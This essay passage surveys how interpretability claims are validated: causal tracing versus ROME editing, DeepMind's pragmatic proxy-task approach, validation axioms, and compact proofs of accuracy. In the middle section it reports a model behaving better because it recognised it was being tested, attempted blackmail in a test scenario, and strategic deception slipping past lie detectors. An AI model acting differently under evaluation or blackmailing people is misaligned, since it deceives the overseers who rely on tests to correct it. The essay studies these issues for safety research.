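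A monitor that misses some cases can still be useful alongside other safeguards. Rob Wiblin suggested, in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. A safety argument that depended on the monitor alone would need a higher detection rate.

### When the right location is the wrong place to edit

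A claim meant to guide repairs has to predict what a repair will do. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* calls for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success. A claim can be a good explanation of where information travels without predicting the effects of an intervention.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* for facts such as the location of the Space Needle. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. The model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", but adding noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that returns when the researchers restore the original MLP outputs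 across five neighbouring layers at a single token.

They then edited the model with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP to make the model give a chosen false answer. One edit aimed to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the model is now certain of it.

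ROME edits a layer chosen from average tracing results. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicted editing success for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. If it did, editing a layer should work better for the facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across facts and layers, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

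Those two percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer.

The follow-up experiments are more convincing. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variation, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer on the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

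They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact, and an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where the model carries the information, but an editor needs to know where a change will be most effective. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Although it wasn't useful for choosing the layer, it was useful for choosing the token. It helped show that MLPs matter at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token.

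The results also show why a successful edit is weak evidence for a localisation claim. Edits at layer 6 succeeded 99% of the time, but edits at other layers worked almost as well, including for facts that tracing had located elsewhere. Someone who edited only layer 6 might have concluded that the facts were stored there. A researcher who uses editing to confirm a location therefore needs to edit other locations too.

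The study covered short factual prompts in English, two older models and whole layers, so it doesn't show that locating a component never helps with editing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later reported that sparse autoencoders performed poorly at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), but it also gave an example of a localisation claim that leads directly to an intervention. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

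### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

The DeepMind team has largely given up on reverse-engineering whole networks, although it doesn't say others should stop. It now starts from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that researchers can study in current models. A project succeeds if it makes progress on that task. In a 2025 talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues that simple methods can outperform complex ones.

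His main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but this was because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They succeeded with only a partial understanding of what was happening in the model.

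This is evidence that the method was useful, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. Subtracting it might have made the model misbehave for some other reason, and the DeepMind team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. According to the post, several other directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't make it attempt blackmail in the test scenario, so the model's stated awareness can change without its behaviour changing. To claim that awareness of the test had suppressed the bad behaviour, researchers would need the same kind of specificity controls as for any other localisation claim.

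In reply to the argument that practical results are enough, Lan and colleagues similarly say that a researcher who claims an intervention works still has to define "works" and show that the benchmark resembles the situations in which people will use the model. The DeepMind team largely agrees, and warns that optimising too hard for a proxy task can defeat the task's purpose. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score but miss strategic deception.

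One reader of the post's Alignment Forum version objected more broadly that demanding a practical benefit steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental steps. The team's main evidence is its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and felt it had learned far more from proxy tasks than from measuring how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. This firsthand account is useful, but there was no comparison group, and six months or a year is a short trial for basic research.

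### What a safety argument would need

A safety argument can't rely only on average performance if rare failures could cause serious harm. It should also cover the intermediate steps of an explanation, because an explanation that gets those steps wrong can still predict the right answers on familiar inputs.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four conditions, called axioms, for a complete explanation. The explanation is a program whose steps correspond to stages of the model. One function translates the model's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates the symbols back. The conditions apply at every step.

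1. If the program runs from the start up to this step, its symbols should match the model's translated activations.
2. If this step alone receives the model's translated activations from the previous stage, its result should also match.
3. If the program replaces everything in the model up to this point, the model's final answer should stay the same.
4. If the program replaces only this stage of the model, the final answer should again stay the same.

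Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Researchers estimate the failure rate by counting failures on a test set. Conditions 1 and 3 are needed because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 20%.

Checking the conditions takes little effort compared with writing the program. Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a small network that does modular addition and to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and at most five variables can be true. They describe the conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. One gap is that a flexible enough translation could do some of the computation itself, as Sutter and colleagues showed with random networks. A safety argument would therefore also have to limit how flexible the translations can be.

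A formal proof can cover the worst case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending most to the largest number and copying it. The researchers turned this explanation into proofs that a given network reaches at least a certain accuracy. For the parts of the network's behaviour that the explanation doesn't cover, they used the values that would do the most harm, a method they call "pessimal ablation".

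| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation makes the proof millions of times shorter but weakens the guarantee. The networks' true accuracy is 99.92%, so the shortest of these proofs leaves almost 30 percentage points unproven. Most of the difficulty comes from small, patternless errors in the weights. These errors do little harm in practice, but if a proof can't show how they combine, its guarantee has to allow for the worst case.

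A wrong explanation can weaken the accuracy guarantee, but a correct proof can never guarantee more accuracy than the network has. A weak guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, so researchers who reject every explanation with a weak guarantee will reject some good ones. Strength alone isn't enough to judge an explanation either, since checking every input gives the best guarantee without any explanation. As *Evaluating Explanations* points out, the method assesses accuracy and simplicity together, because a good explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short proof.

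The method is still limited. Gross and colleagues used four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which they could check every input. Adding a fifth number would take about 80 times as many calculations. Their networks had one attention head and no MLPs. Wilson Wu and colleagues later used such proofs on the networks in the group-multiplication dispute, which were also small. A proof also needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for picking the largest number but not for refusing dangerous requests.

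Under the heading "Guides, not Doctrines", Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that researchers could apply to larger models now and that anyone could challenge and revise. The guidelines would avoid fixed thresholds where the right one varies from case to case. If researchers couldn't follow a guideline, auditors would estimate how much uncertainty that adds. Review would continue after publication on a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and, if an assumption turned out to be false, warn people following the claim.

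In an invented example, auditors check a study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks as urgent. They reproduce the main results and find nothing wrong with the altered prompts. But the researchers measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose patching a component raises that probability from 30% to 45% and raises the probability of "non-urgent" by the same amount, while other words become less likely. The researchers would count this as success, although the model is no closer to choosing "urgent". When the auditors recalculate the results as logit differences, several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one. They decide that doctors can't rely on the study until the researchers repeat it with a better metric, registered in advance. The same study might have been good enough if it had only been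 used to suggest the next experiment.

### Where the positions disagree

Leavitt and Morcos agree with the DeepMind team that researchers should make predictions that could fail. Leavitt and Morcos want hypotheses about causal mechanisms inside the network, while the DeepMind team wants the final test to be about something other than interpretability concepts. The team regards "steering with this vector increases blackmail" as better evidence than "this feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent awareness of being tested". Hase and colleagues' results support the DeepMind team on editing, since tracing was a poor guide to which layer to change. They also show the limits of the team's approach, because successfully changing the model's behaviour didn't reveal where the fact was stored.

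Proponents of the proof-based and pragmatic approaches also disagree about whether partial explanations are worth measuring for their own sake. The DeepMind team complains that nobody knows what a lower but still substantial approximation error means for the usefulness of a sparse autoencoder. In principle, compact proofs give the incompleteness of an explanation a clear meaning, because they convert it into how much accuracy the researcher can guarantee. The team would probably reply that this has worked only on toy networks. It doesn't consider toy models, or even GPT-2 small, reliably useful for safety research, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models. A strong guarantee for a model in practical use would be good evidence against this view.

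Lan and colleagues differ from the DeepMind team mainly over shared standards. They argue that work on standards should begin now, because early attempts would expose disagreements and the field will become harder to organise as it grows. The group-multiplication dispute offers some support for this, although researchers resolved it without shared guidelines. Lan and colleagues haven't yet tested their platform. A fair trial would give auditors a mixture of sound and deliberately flawed studies and count how many of each they accepted, with and without the guidelines.
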